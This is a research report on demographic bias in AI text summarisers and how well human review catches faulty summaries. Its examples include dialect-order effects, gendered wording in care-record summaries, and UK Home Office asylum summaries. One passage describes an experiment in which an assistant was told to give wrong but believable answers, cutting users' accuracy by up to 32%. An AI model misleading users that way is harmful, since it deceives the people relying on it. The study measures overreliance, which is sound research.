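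Across seven summarisers, the average gap was 0.04 when the tweets were in mixed order. When the tweets were grouped by dialect, it rose to between 0.09 and 0.14, and the group that came first usually benefited. BART's gap rose from 0.01 to as much as 0.23. The quality of the text stayed about the same. Shuffling the tweets is easy and largely closes the gap for models like BART.

Changing the order of the tweets would not have helped Claude 3 Opus, whose gap was 0.05 or 0.06 in every order. Its summaries were always closest to the White-aligned tweets. That may reflect style more than content, since a summary in standard English will resemble tweets in standard English. Order also had no significant effect on the 13 newer models in the 2026 news study, although that study used full articles grouped by politics rather than tweets grouped by dialect.

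### Which remedies reached the summaries

Bolukbasi and colleagues tested their method only on embeddings, and Krishna and colleagues tested the quality of summaries but not their bias. Neither study directly tested whether its remedy would make summaries treat people more fairly. Garimella and colleagues measured bias in both the encoder and the summaries, and their results are a reason to distrust any remedy that has improved only an intrinsic score.

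Researchers tested adapters, pruning, counting prompts and shuffling on summaries, but mainly to measure the balance between groups of opinions, and a care record about one person has no such groups. A developer who used one of these remedies on care records would need to repeat the identity-swap test on the finished system and check that the summaries had not become fairer by leaving out more about everyone.

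## Why human review before release is recommended and what a reviewer can see

The remedies that made summaries fairer did not remove all of the bias, and an organisation that buys a summariser usually can't retrain it. The organisation can still use human review, in which a person checks a summary against its source before anyone relies on it. Researchers who build summarisers have warned of inherited bias, but the firmest instructions to check summaries come from courts and other institutions that use them.

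### From warnings to instructions

SummVis is a program that displays a summary beside its source. Its makers, Vig, Kryściński and colleagues, caution in *SUMMVIS* (2021) that biases in news reporting can pass into a model trained on that reporting and may grow stronger in the model's output. They add that the program's embeddings may link professions with a gender, and ask users to be aware of this. They do not ask anyone to check summaries before publishing them.

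They also wrote that they knew of no research on ethical bias in summarisation, although some already existed. *Responsible AI Considerations in Text Summarization Research* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2023) cites studies from 2018 and 2019 on whether summaries fairly represent authors from different demographic groups. Without that research, a warning could state that bias was possible but not describe what it would look like in a summary.

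Liu and colleagues reviewed 333 papers on summarisation from 2020 to 2022. Fewer than 15% engaged with responsible-AI issues, such as bias and other possible harms. Nearly 70% presented a new system, but only about 22% considered current or potential users. More than half of the new systems were for general use or had no stated purpose. A developer who hasn't considered that a social worker might read a care summary can't say which facts the social worker must not miss, so the social worker has to work out what to check. These papers predate ChatGPT, which made summarisers widely available, and practice may have changed since.

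### Rules for courts and public authorities

Institutions responsible for the accuracy of their documents give more specific instructions. Federal Judicial Affairs Canada, a government office that supports judges, tells users of one legal research tool to compare the tool's AI summaries with the full text.

The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees the country's federal judiciary, issued its first AI guidelines in 2024. In *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts*, Felsky and Eltis (2024) warn of bias in AI output and of misplaced trust in systems that seem infallible. They want judges to verify AI output "if at all possible", but concede in a footnote that human verification may stop being possible as models evolve.

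The Canadian Judicial Council released a second edition of its AI guidelines on 20 October 2026. *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026) reports that the aim has moved from raising awareness of risks to encouraging judges to use AI in line with judicial principles. An appendix gives examples of appropriate, high-risk and inappropriate uses. Judges will not normally have to disclose their own use of AI, and they remain solely responsible for work in which it gave only administrative, organisational or editorial help. Courts, as institutions, must be ready to explain how they evaluated and approved their AI systems and how they oversee them. In a survey by Canadian Lawyer, eleven courts said that the Council's principles shape their judges' approach to generative AI.

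Other courts distinguish between summarising and judging. Bronskill (2026) quotes Canada's chief justice, Richard Wagner, who accepts that AI might summarise documents but says it should never analyse the facts and the law to reach a judgment. CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026) reports that Quebec's courts allow AI for some supporting tasks but not for assessing evidence. This distinction is hard to maintain, because a summariser influences the analysis when it selects which facts a judge sees. The Supreme Court of Victoria, in Australia, is stricter. It permits summaries from approved tools, but according to Digital Watch's *Practice Note on AI issued by Australia’s Supreme Court of Victoria*, they do not replace reading or listening to the evidence and submissions.

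As adopted in 2024, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output correctly, override it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III include assessing who qualifies for public benefits and helping courts to research facts and law. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare material for a person's assessment, so a summariser used for these purposes is not always covered.

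Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the EU AI Act in July 2026. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 14. The European Commission now gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for Annex III systems, sixteen months later than the original date. Its *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* puts the full roll-out at 2 August 2028.

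### The argument for review

The case for review as a safeguard against inherited bias has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Pretrained language models carry associations between social groups and traits, and some of these reach the summaries.
2. A model's intrinsic bias scores do not show which summaries the bias has affected.
3. The known remedies reduce bias without removing it.
4. A faulty summary does harm when someone relies on it.
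5. Therefore, a person should check the summary before anyone relies on it.

The evidence for the first three premises is good, although the size of the problem varies greatly between models. The fourth premise fits allocational harm best, because Mrs Smith loses no hours of care until a manager acts on the summary. A demeaning sentence can do harm as soon as somebody reads it, but a check before release could prevent that harm too.

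The conclusion also depends on the reviewer being able to see the fault. A reviewer who can't see it will approve the summary, and colleagues may then trust it more than they would an unchecked one. The four premises are also reasons to choose a fairer model or to do without a summariser. Review is therefore best seen as a safeguard against the faults that remain after a careful choice of model.

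### What one summary can show

A false nationality is among the easier faults to find. A reviewer who reads that Jung Lee is one of South Korea's best-known writers can check the article and find that Lee is French. "Somali-born", in the summary of the bus depot story, takes longer to check. The article gives no birthplace, so the reviewer has to read all of it to be sure that nothing supports the word.

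The software SummVis can help with this search by marking names in a summary that do not occur in the source. In one example from Vig and colleagues, it showed that three of four models had inserted people who were not in the article. One of these people was Farai Sevenzo, the journalist whose name BART added hundreds of times in Steen and Markert's experiment.

A standard automatic score was misleading in the same example. The human-written summary named a man, Timothy Winslow, whom the article also didn't mention. The score is higher when a summary's words resemble those in the human-written summary, and the invented name "David" was scored as more similar to "Timothy" (0.28) than the accurate word "man" was (0.21).

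Whether a statement is false can be a matter of judgement, even with the source open. In *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?*, Koh, Ju and colleagues (2022) had three people check 408 summaries that versions of BART and PEGASUS had generated from long documents. On average, 35% of the summaries of scientific papers and 81% of the summaries of government reports contained factual errors. Those models are outdated, but the checkers' level of agreement is still informative. On average, 84% of them agreed with the majority about a sentence. After a correction for chance, agreement was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement.

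When a summary omits something, the reviewer has no statement to check against the source. One of Gemma's summaries leaves out a woman's neck fracture, and only someone who knows the record will notice. SummVis, a program by Vig and colleagues, has the same limitation. They sort the relationship between summary and source into copying, paraphrase, hallucination and misinterpretation, and all four start from words in the summary. The program also underlines source passages that match the summary, but a summary has to leave out most of a long document, so missing underlining doesn't show which omissions matter.

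Sometimes the summariser never receives the missing fact. The standard versions of BART and PEGASUS accept only 1,024 tokens, but the documents Koh and colleagues used averaged more than 6,000. They estimated that a model reading only the first 1,024 would miss about 80% of the important content. A reader couldn't tell from a well-written summary that the model had seen only part of the document. Current models accept much longer documents, but a user can still upload half a file by mistake.

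Bias in wording is even harder for a reviewer to detect. If the source says "unable to wash" and the summary says "requires assistance with washing", a reviewer can see the difference and may reasonably accept it. The change is evidence of bias only if the summariser softens women's records in this way more often than men's, which a reviewer cannot tell from a single summary.

### Why twenty summaries of each are too few

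Gemma used "unable" 276 times in 3,702 summaries of women and 373 times in 3,702 summaries of men, although the two sets of records described the same needs. A reviewer who read 20 summaries of each could expect:

women: 276 / 3,702 × 20 ≈ 1.5 uses

men: 373 / 3,702 × 20 ≈ 2.0 uses

Nobody would notice a difference of half a word, and even a reviewer who counted could easily get the wrong answer. If each use is independent of the others, the men's summaries would contain the word more often in only about half of such comparisons, the women's would in about 29%, and the rest would be ties.

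A larger sample helps because the expected gap grows in proportion to the number of summaries, n, while random variation grows only with its square root. Dividing the gap by its standard deviation gives:

z = n × (0.1008 − 0.0746) / √(n × (0.1008 + 0.0746))

The figures in brackets are the average number of uses per summary for men and women. A difference is conventionally significant when z reaches 1.96, which here requires about 980 summaries for each gender. With that many, a real difference of this size would be significant only about half the time. Raising the chance to 80% requires about 2,000 for each gender. These estimates are rough because Gemma summarised every record several times, so its uses of the word were not fully independent.

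A social worker who checked five summaries of women and five of men each week would need nearly four years to check 980 of each. The result would still be ambiguous, because the men and women in a real caseload differ in their circumstances. If the men were in worse health, even an unbiased summariser would use "unable" more often about them.

Some patterns are easier to see than others. Twenty of Gemma's summaries of women would contain the word "text" about 27 times, compared with 15 times in 20 summaries of men. A reviewer might notice this but dismiss it as a harmless habit. The word "disabled" appeared so rarely that a reviewer of 40 summaries would probably never see it.

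### What a review has to include

Organisations release two things: the summariser, when they give it to their staff, and each summary, when they put it into a file or send it to someone. A check on individual summaries can catch false statements and omissions. Differences between groups require a test of the summariser itself. A complete review therefore has four parts:

| Part of the review | Fault it can reveal | When to do it |
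|---|---|---|
| Source beside the summary | False statements | For each summary |
| List of facts that must appear | Omissions and lost qualifiers | For each summary |
| Copies with the identity swapped | Different treatment of the same facts | Before use, and after any change to the model or prompt |
| Counts by group | Small differences in wording or omissions | On the swapped copies, then regularly on real summaries |

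The reviewer compares the summary with the source and looks for a passage that supports each statement. Statements about a person's origin, abilities and choices need particular care. The statement in a BART summary that a woman "continues to make unwise decisions" would fail this check if the record said only that she did not want support.

The list of facts depends on what the summary is for. For a care record, it might include diagnoses, falls, tasks the person cannot do, and who helps them. The reviewer should fill in the list from the source before reading the summary, because a fluent summary can seem complete even when it leaves facts out. For the bus depot story, the list would include the speaker's job, the number of buses and the possible closure. The summary "A woman from the bus depot says eleven buses need new brakes" leaves out her job and the possible closure. The list should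 also keep the source's wording where the strength of a statement matters, as in "may have to close" or "unable to wash".

A list protects only the facts that someone thought to include. One summary of a man's life story left out his early success at school, and a list built around health needs would not have prevented that.

The tester should run both the original and the swapped copy at least twice, as Nghiem and colleagues did, to allow for random variation. A swapped copy can also help with a single important case, because a fact that appears in only one of the two summaries is worth checking in the source, whether gender or chance caused the difference.

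Counts should cover the listed facts as well as individual words, because a summary can drop "unable" and keep the meaning in another phrase, but leaving out a fall always loses information. For real summaries, the useful figure is the share of listed facts in the source that also appear in the summary, calculated separately for each group because one group may have more health problems to report.

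The institution should do the counting, since no individual reviewer sees enough summaries. Felsky and Eltis similarly ask courts to assess any AI system formally before introducing it and to carry out further assessments while using it. The effects they list include those on workload, privacy, access to justice and the court's reputation. They don't list differences between social groups, although in another guideline they tell judges to avoid introducing bias. A court could therefore follow the assessment guideline fully and still miss what happened with Gemma.

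### The objection from cost

People use summarisers to avoid reading, but a reviewer has to do much of that reading to check a summary thoroughly. The time this takes depends mainly on the length of the source. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer can read a 500-word pen portrait in two minutes. A government report of 6,000 tokens, or perhaps 4,500 words, takes about 18 minutes. For a care record that covers decades, checking a summary could take as long as writing one.

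Reviewers can save time by checking only a random sample of summaries. This gives a good estimate of how often the summariser makes mistakes, but it does little to protect the people described in the faulty summaries. If reviewers check one summary in ten, about nine in ten of the faulty ones will go unchecked.

Programs can help choose which summaries need a person's attention. The best single automatic score that Koh and colleagues tested correlated at 0.51 with human judgements of accuracy on government reports, and averaging two scores raised this to 0.59. On scientific papers, the same average reached only 0.38. Later tools may do better, but scores like these can only rank summaries for review, and can't show that a low-priority summary is safe. They also measure accuracy, so a true summary that leaves out the fracture may still score highly.

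A better way to limit the effort of review is to match the depth of the check to how much depends on the summary. Someone deciding whether to open a news article needs little protection, but an official using a summary to set someone's hours of care needs the full check. Swapped copies and counts take less effort than they appear to, because software handles most of the steps and the organisation repeats the full test only when the system changes. If fully checking a single summary would take more time than the summary saves, the official should read the source instead. The Victorian court in effect requires this of its judges, who can use a summary to find their way around a case but still have to read the evidence.

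### Reviewers' own biases

Reviewers grew up among the same stereotypes that models learn from text. A reviewer who expects an 84-year-old woman to cope at home may see nothing odd in a summary that calls her "independent and able to maintain her personal care". Reviewers can also add stigmatising language, as clinicians did to the AI-drafted notes that Zhou and colleagues studied.

This is a good objection to simply asking someone whether a summary looks fair, but it has less force against the four-part review, which relies less on the reviewer's impression. The organisation chooses the kinds of facts on the list before anyone knows whose record it is, and for some documents it can hide the name and gender while the reviewer fills in the list. It can also count the listed facts in the summaries before and after review. The reviewers are correcting the summariser's bias if the gap between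 men and women shrinks, and adding their own if it grows.

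## How well human reviewers catch faults in AI summaries

Human review helps only if reviewers notice the faults. Three experiments from 2026 measured how much AI summaries and answers sway their readers, though none tested social bias. Figures from everyday use come from Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, which uses AI to summarise asylum interviews and relies on its officials to catch mistakes.

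### Checking a summary against memory

A doctor who checks an AI draft after a consultation may rely on memory rather than a recording. *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) tested whether reading a faulty summary changes what people remember.

The researchers first checked how good the summaries were. One clip they used was a 25-second animation in which a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), they asked two consumer AI systems for factual, neutral summaries of this clip and a nearly identical one. Nineteen of the 20 summaries did not mention the collision. On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the key details, as the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported in *AI摘要恐釀虛假記憶 喬治城大學研究示警法律應用風險* (2026).

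In the second part, about 330 people watched a video of the accident and, 24 to 48 hours later, read either an accurate or a misleading summary of it. They then took a recognition test on the original event. Accuracy on the key details was 83.6% after the accurate summary and 44.8% after the misleading one. Knowing that an AI had written the summary made no difference, and neither did participants' familiarity with AI or trust in it.

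The AI systems in the study mostly erred by leaving things out, but the people in the memory experiment read a summary that got a detail wrong. The drop to 44.8% therefore does not measure how a summary that omits the collision affects memory.

The experiment also tested memory rather than checking, because participants, unlike a reviewer with the source open, could not look up a doubtful detail. The result is a good reason for reviewers to check a summary against a recording or transcript, even if they were in the room. It also supports listing the important facts before reading the summary, because reading it may change the reviewer's idea of what happened.

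### Influence that readers do not notice

Distrust of AI may not protect a reviewer either. *First Impressions* (2026) examined how people use AI summaries shown with user reviews. Participants said they valued the AI summaries less than the reviews, and sided with the reviews when the two conflicted. But the AI summary was the stronger influence about twice as often as participants said it was. Some participants were swayed by summaries they had marked as unhelpful.

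The researchers conclude that labels, confidence scores and other measures meant to make people more sceptical may not work in cases like this, because the participants were already sceptical. They suggest asking users to think about how the AI has affected their judgement. The study did not test whether people spotted errors, but it gives reason for caution when reviewers say a summary did not influence them.

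In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), about 900 people looked for information in videos with an AI assistant's help. In the third round of one version of the experiment, the researchers told the assistant to give wrong but believable answers, and participants' accuracy fell by up to 32%. This test is harsher than what most reviewers face, because the assistant was instructed to mislead participants every time. But a summariser's ordinary mistakes can also be believable.

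### Errors and social bias

None of these experiments tested faults that depended on a person's social group. The results probably apply to the false nationalities that Ladhak and colleagues found, because a false nationality is a wrong detail. But a reviewer who shares the stereotype, and expects someone called Jung Lee to be Korean, could find the error harder to catch.

The experiments are less informative about softened wording. A reviewer may notice it and still accept it, so the problem is not one of memory or attention.

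Zhou and colleagues' study of clinical notes provides some evidence on how reviewers handle biased language. Clinicians editing AI drafts added more stigmatising terms than they removed. But they were doing ordinary editing, and might do better if asked to look for such terms.

### How many faults there are to find

The number of faulty summaries that remain after review depends on two things:

share still faulty = share faulty before review × (1 − share of faulty summaries that reviewers catch)

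If 20% of summaries are faulty and reviewers catch half of those, 10% of all summaries are still faulty when people rely on them.

Estimates of how many AI summaries contain faults vary with the task and the definition of a fault. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that most news summaries from three browsers were mostly accurate, but only 12.1% of Chrome's, 25.3% of Edge's and 42.1% of Comet's were fully accurate. One summary contradicted its article by correcting a factual error. A reviewer who compared the two would have found a harmless mismatch.

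Summaries of legal evidence had more serious faults. *Can LLMs Create Legally Relevant Summaries and Analyses of Videos?* (2025) rated AI summaries of 120 video clips. Of these summaries, 55% had no factual errors and 64.2% included every legally relevant event. Only 37.5% earned the top rating, which required both.

The share of faulty summaries that reviewers catch is harder to measure because someone has to know which summaries are faulty. One way to find out is to have experts check every summary separately, as the Home Office did in its pilot.

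### The Home Office pilot

People who claim asylum in Britain explain in an interview why they fear returning home. The transcript can be 50 pages or longer, and a Home Office official, called a decision-maker, uses it to decide whether to grant the claim. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses the transcript into a short document. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026) reports that the tool runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The report is the result of a six-month investigation by Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation that wants the Home Office to stop using the tool.

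The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot that ran in two eight-week phases in 2024. Sixty decision-makers used the tool in the first phase and 45 in the second, with a comparison group of 15 each time. Those with the tool logged 334 cases and the comparison groups logged 95.

Technical specialists read every summary before a decision-maker could use it, and removed 9% for inaccuracies or missing information. Because the decision-makers never saw these faulty summaries, the pilot could not measure how many they would have caught themselves.

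Even so, six of the 26 users who answered the survey (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries they received. With so few responses, the percentage is imprecise. The Home Office left out a second survey that drew six replies. It did not report whether the doubts were justified, so the 23% figure does not show how many faults the specialists missed.

The summaries had no references showing where in the transcript each statement came from, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. A decision-maker who doubts one sentence may therefore have to search 50 pages, and some of those interviewed said they saved little time as a result.

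### Where the 23 minutes came from

On average, decision-makers with the tool took 23 minutes (32%) less to review a transcript, which implies about 49 minutes with the tool and 72 without it. The officials recorded their own times, and the Home Office chose the two offices because they were available, not because they were typical.

Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, argues that the time saved is time officials would have spent reading the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. Users told the Home Office instead that the summary refreshed their memory and gave them the basis of the claim. Both could be true. Someone who already knows the outline of a story can read the whole of it faster without skipping any. But a third of the time is a large saving on a document that officials still have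 to read in full, and the evaluation does not report how much of each transcript they read.

An official who interviewed the claimant and later uses a summary of the interview to refresh their memory is in much the same position as the people who watched the car accident. If a detail in the summary is wrong, the official's memory may not be a reliable check on it.

The Home Office also looked at whether the tool had made decisions worse. Assessors reviewed a sample of decisions and upheld a similar proportion with and without the tool. None of the reasons they gave for rejecting a decision concerned the tool. The Home Office did not publish the sample size, and all the summaries had passed the specialists' check, so the result is weak evidence about decisions made with unchecked summaries.

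After the second phase, the evaluators held 11 interviews with officials to find out whether they relied on the tool too much. Nobody felt that the summary had influenced a decision. These self-reports are weak evidence, because participants in *First Impressions* underestimated how much AI summaries influenced them.

### Checks after the rollout

The tool went into general use on 27 April 2026. A week earlier, Norris, the minister then responsible, had cited the 9% and 23% from the pilot in *Asylum* (2026), a written answer to a parliamentary question about error rates. On 28 April, Norris answered a second question, about how the Home Office would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. Norris said that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that arrangements for evaluation and feedback were still being set out, but did not mention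 any check by specialists before use.

Specialists have since checked a sample. Illingworth, citing a freedom of information reply from the Home Office, reports that, of 203 summaries, 139 passed and 45 failed. *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* (2026), from the immigration law information service EIN, gives the same total and a matching failure rate of 22%.

These figures leave 19 summaries unaccounted for. Illingworth says that a summary that fails or that a checker flags goes to a second review, so checkers may have flagged these 19 without passing or failing them. In that case, 64 summaries should have gone to a second review, but the published total for that stage is 56. The other eight may still have been awaiting review, though this is not in either account. The first-stage failure rate was between 22% and 32%, depending on what happened to the 19.

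At the second review, 30 of the 56 failed. That is 15% of the original 203.

| | Pilot, 2024 | After rollout, April to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries that specialists checked | All | 203 |
| What made a summary fail | Inaccuracies or missing information | Not useful, or a low score for consistency |
| Share that failed | 9% | 22% at the first check, 15% after the second |

Open Rights Group points out that both later rates are well above 9%. The comparison is not exact, because the specialists used different standards. Under the later rules, a summary can fail for not being useful, a criterion not mentioned for the pilot figure. But the later rules are also more lenient about missing information, so the true deterioration could be larger than the difference between the rates.

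### How small a share 0.3% is

Open Rights Group says that the specialists checked just 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. The Home Office has not published the number of summaries, so this is an estimate. It takes the average of 17,515 asylum cases that the department handles each month and multiplies it by four:

203 / (17,515 × 4) = 203 / 70,060 ≈ 0.29%

The real share is probably higher. The tool was in general use for only the last few days of April, and counting only three months of cases would bring the share to about 0.39%. The monthly figure may also count some cases more than once, since only about 58,500 people's cases were awaiting an initial decision in October 2025. Not every case handled in a month will have needed a new summary.

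The correction makes little practical difference. Even if the tool had produced only 10,000 summaries, specialists would not have checked 98% of them. A random sample of 203 is enough to estimate the overall failure rate to within about six percentage points, but at a rate of 22%, about 2,200 of the 10,000 would have failed if checked.

Caseworkers can report a bad summary by writing to a dedicated inbox. Illingworth found that it received seven reports in four months. If there were 2,200 faulty summaries in that time, that is about one report for every 314 of them. Illingworth rightly warns that voluntary reporting always misses cases, and a busy official may spot a mistake and ignore the summary without reporting it. The Home Office therefore cannot rely on the inbox to find out how many faults officials caught.

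### Missing facts cannot fail a summary on their own

The specialists score each summary on five criteria, including relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview. According to the Home Office's reply, which Illingworth quotes, a summary fails if the specialist finds it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or gives it 2 or less for factual consistency, but a low relevance score alone does not make it fail.

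Suppose a woman says in her interview that the police detained her twice, and the summary mentions only the first time. Everything in the summary agrees with the transcript, so it can score well for consistency. It conveys the gist of her claim, so a specialist could call it useful. It would pass, even though the second detention might determine whether she would be in danger if she returned.

Under the rule, a specialist can still fail a summary with a serious omission by judging it not useful, but this is left to the specialist's discretion. Omissions are the type of fault that decision-makers are least likely to notice. In the pilot, missing information was itself a reason to remove a summary.

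### What the Home Office expects of caseworkers

The Home Office's main answer to its critics is that people make the decisions. In Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), a spokesperson says that trained caseworkers decide every claim and that the AI tools only help them navigate interview records and policy information. The spokesperson adds that officials cannot use the tools in isolation, and that the department regularly monitors the tools' performance and has promised to publish updated evaluations.

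This answers the charge that a computer decides who gets asylum, but it answers the worry about reliance on the tool less fully. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that the tool shapes what caseworkers see before they make a decision, and that caseworkers do not have to verify its output against the source. Norris's rule that they must read all the evidence does not require that check. A caseworker could read the whole transcript without comparing it with the summary, and could remember the summary's version of an event.

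A summary can do only limited damage if officials read every transcript carefully, but whether they do depends partly on how much time they have. *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026), by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, includes a July 2025 survey of 252 decision-makers. Of these, 84% said senior managers prioritised the quantity of their output and 2% said quality, while 86% disagreed that their targets were at the right level. Only six respondents had used the summarisation tool, so the survey describes the conditions in which the Home Office introduced it, not the tool's effects.

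The inspector found other reasons to doubt that officials would catch most faults. About 42% of decision-makers left in the year to May 2025, typically after 11 months in the job. The Home Office had hired more than 800 decision-makers in 2023 without testing the skills they would need, such as analysing evidence. The inspector calculated that 54% of decisions in the year to October 2025 met the department's quality standard, against a target of 75%.

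Experts also make mistakes when they check other people's work. Senior caseworkers assess the technical specialists who review asylum decisions, and they rated only 38% of the decision reviews they examined as satisfactory. Specialists with the same job title screened the summaries in the pilot. The figure does not apply directly to summaries, because judging a decision is harder than comparing a summary with a transcript, but it is a reason not to treat a specialist's approval as proof that a summary is sound.

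Staff do not always follow the rules either. The inspector found that some had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot inappropriately in interviews and decision letters, although the Home Office does not permit Copilot for this work. Managers said they had dealt with these cases.

Illingworth reports that the department's mandatory quality checks on decisions do not cover the summary. Assessors check whether the official considered all the evidence. An assessor who finds a fact missing from a decision would also have to read the summary to trace the mistake to it.

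It is also unclear whether the time saved has led to faster decisions. According to EIN, Open Rights Group calculated that the monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than a year earlier, and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29%. Changes in staffing, policy or the mix of cases could explain both, so these figures do not show that the tool slowed decisions. They do not show a benefit either, so the 23 minutes saved in the pilot remain the main published evidence of one.

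### The person who could spot the omission

Claimants know what they said in their interviews and which parts mattered most. They can correct the interview record, but Illingworth notes that they cannot see the summary. Anna Turley, Norris's successor, confirmed in August 2026 that the Home Office does not specifically tell claimants that it uses AI when considering their claims.

Decision-makers are poor reviewers because they don't already know what happened to the claimant. Claimants do, so they would be useful reviewers. The woman whom the police detained twice would immediately see that the summary mentioned only one arrest. Showing her the summary would take time and might require a translation, and some claimants would dispute accurate wording that hurt their case. The Home Office already accepts those difficulties with the transcript, which is much longer.

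In a legal opinion from March 2026, three barristers concluded that parts of the Home Office's use of AI are likely to be unlawful, especially where applicants do not know about it. EIN reports that they see possible breaches of procedural fairness, data protection and equality law. The opinion is not a court ruling, and Open Rights Group, which commissioned and paid for it, opposes the tools.

Outside scrutiny has been limited so far. Ministers plan no independent audit because, they say, the tools are still at an early stage. In June 2026 the Information Commissioner, who rules on disputes over public access to official information, decided that the Home Office could withhold information about how it had evaluated its pilots (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). The borders inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing topics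 for next year's inspections, but has not confirmed that the tools will be among them.

### Results by nationality, gender and language

The Home Office has published one result relevant to whether the summarisation tool treats groups differently. In the pilot, the outcomes of claims from the most common nationality did not differ significantly between officials with the tool and those without it. The department did not name the nationality or give the numbers, and acknowledged that the pilot was too small to test for differences across all characteristics. It published nothing on gender or the language of claimants' interviews.

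A non-significant result from a pilot of this size gives little reassurance. If a fifth of the logged cases came from the most common nationality, the comparison was between 67 cases with the tool and 19 without. With about half of the claims succeeding, the success rates would have had to differ by about 25 percentage points for the difference to be significant. The pilot also compared decisions, not summaries, and specialists had already removed the summaries they considered faulty.

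The Home Office says it has completed equality impact assessments, which consider how a policy could affect different groups, and that these show it complies with its legal duty. Alsherif and Deen noted in June 2026 that it had not published them, and Illingworth found the same in October. The published figures for the 203 summaries also do not break down the failures by group.

Such a breakdown would help only a little. If 50 of the 203 summaries were about women and the true failure rate was 22%, the observed rate could easily fall anywhere from about 10% to 34% by chance. The specialists would need to check far more summaries to tell whether the tool failed more often for women than for men, or for Eritreans than for Iranians.

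Critics expect a difference but have not measured one either. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) bases its argument about bias on a second AI tool, which searches the Home Office's notes on conditions in other countries. Those notes are already summaries, which the search tool summarises again, and Open Rights Group fears that people with unusual claims will lose out. The summarisation tool could have a similar weakness if it recognises familiar kinds of persecution better than unfamiliar ones, but nobody has published a test of this.

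An identity-swap test worked well for care records but would be harder to run on asylum interviews. Changing a claimant's country from Iran to Eritrea would make an account of arrest by the Iranian police incoherent, and many claims depend on the claimant's gender. A tester could change little beyond the claimant's name, and their gender in claims where it plays no part. To test for bias by nationality or language, the Home Office would have to take real interviews from each group, have specialists list the important facts in each one, and count how many of those facts reach the summary. Specialists have already scored 203 summaries for missing facts, so part of that information exists for those cases.
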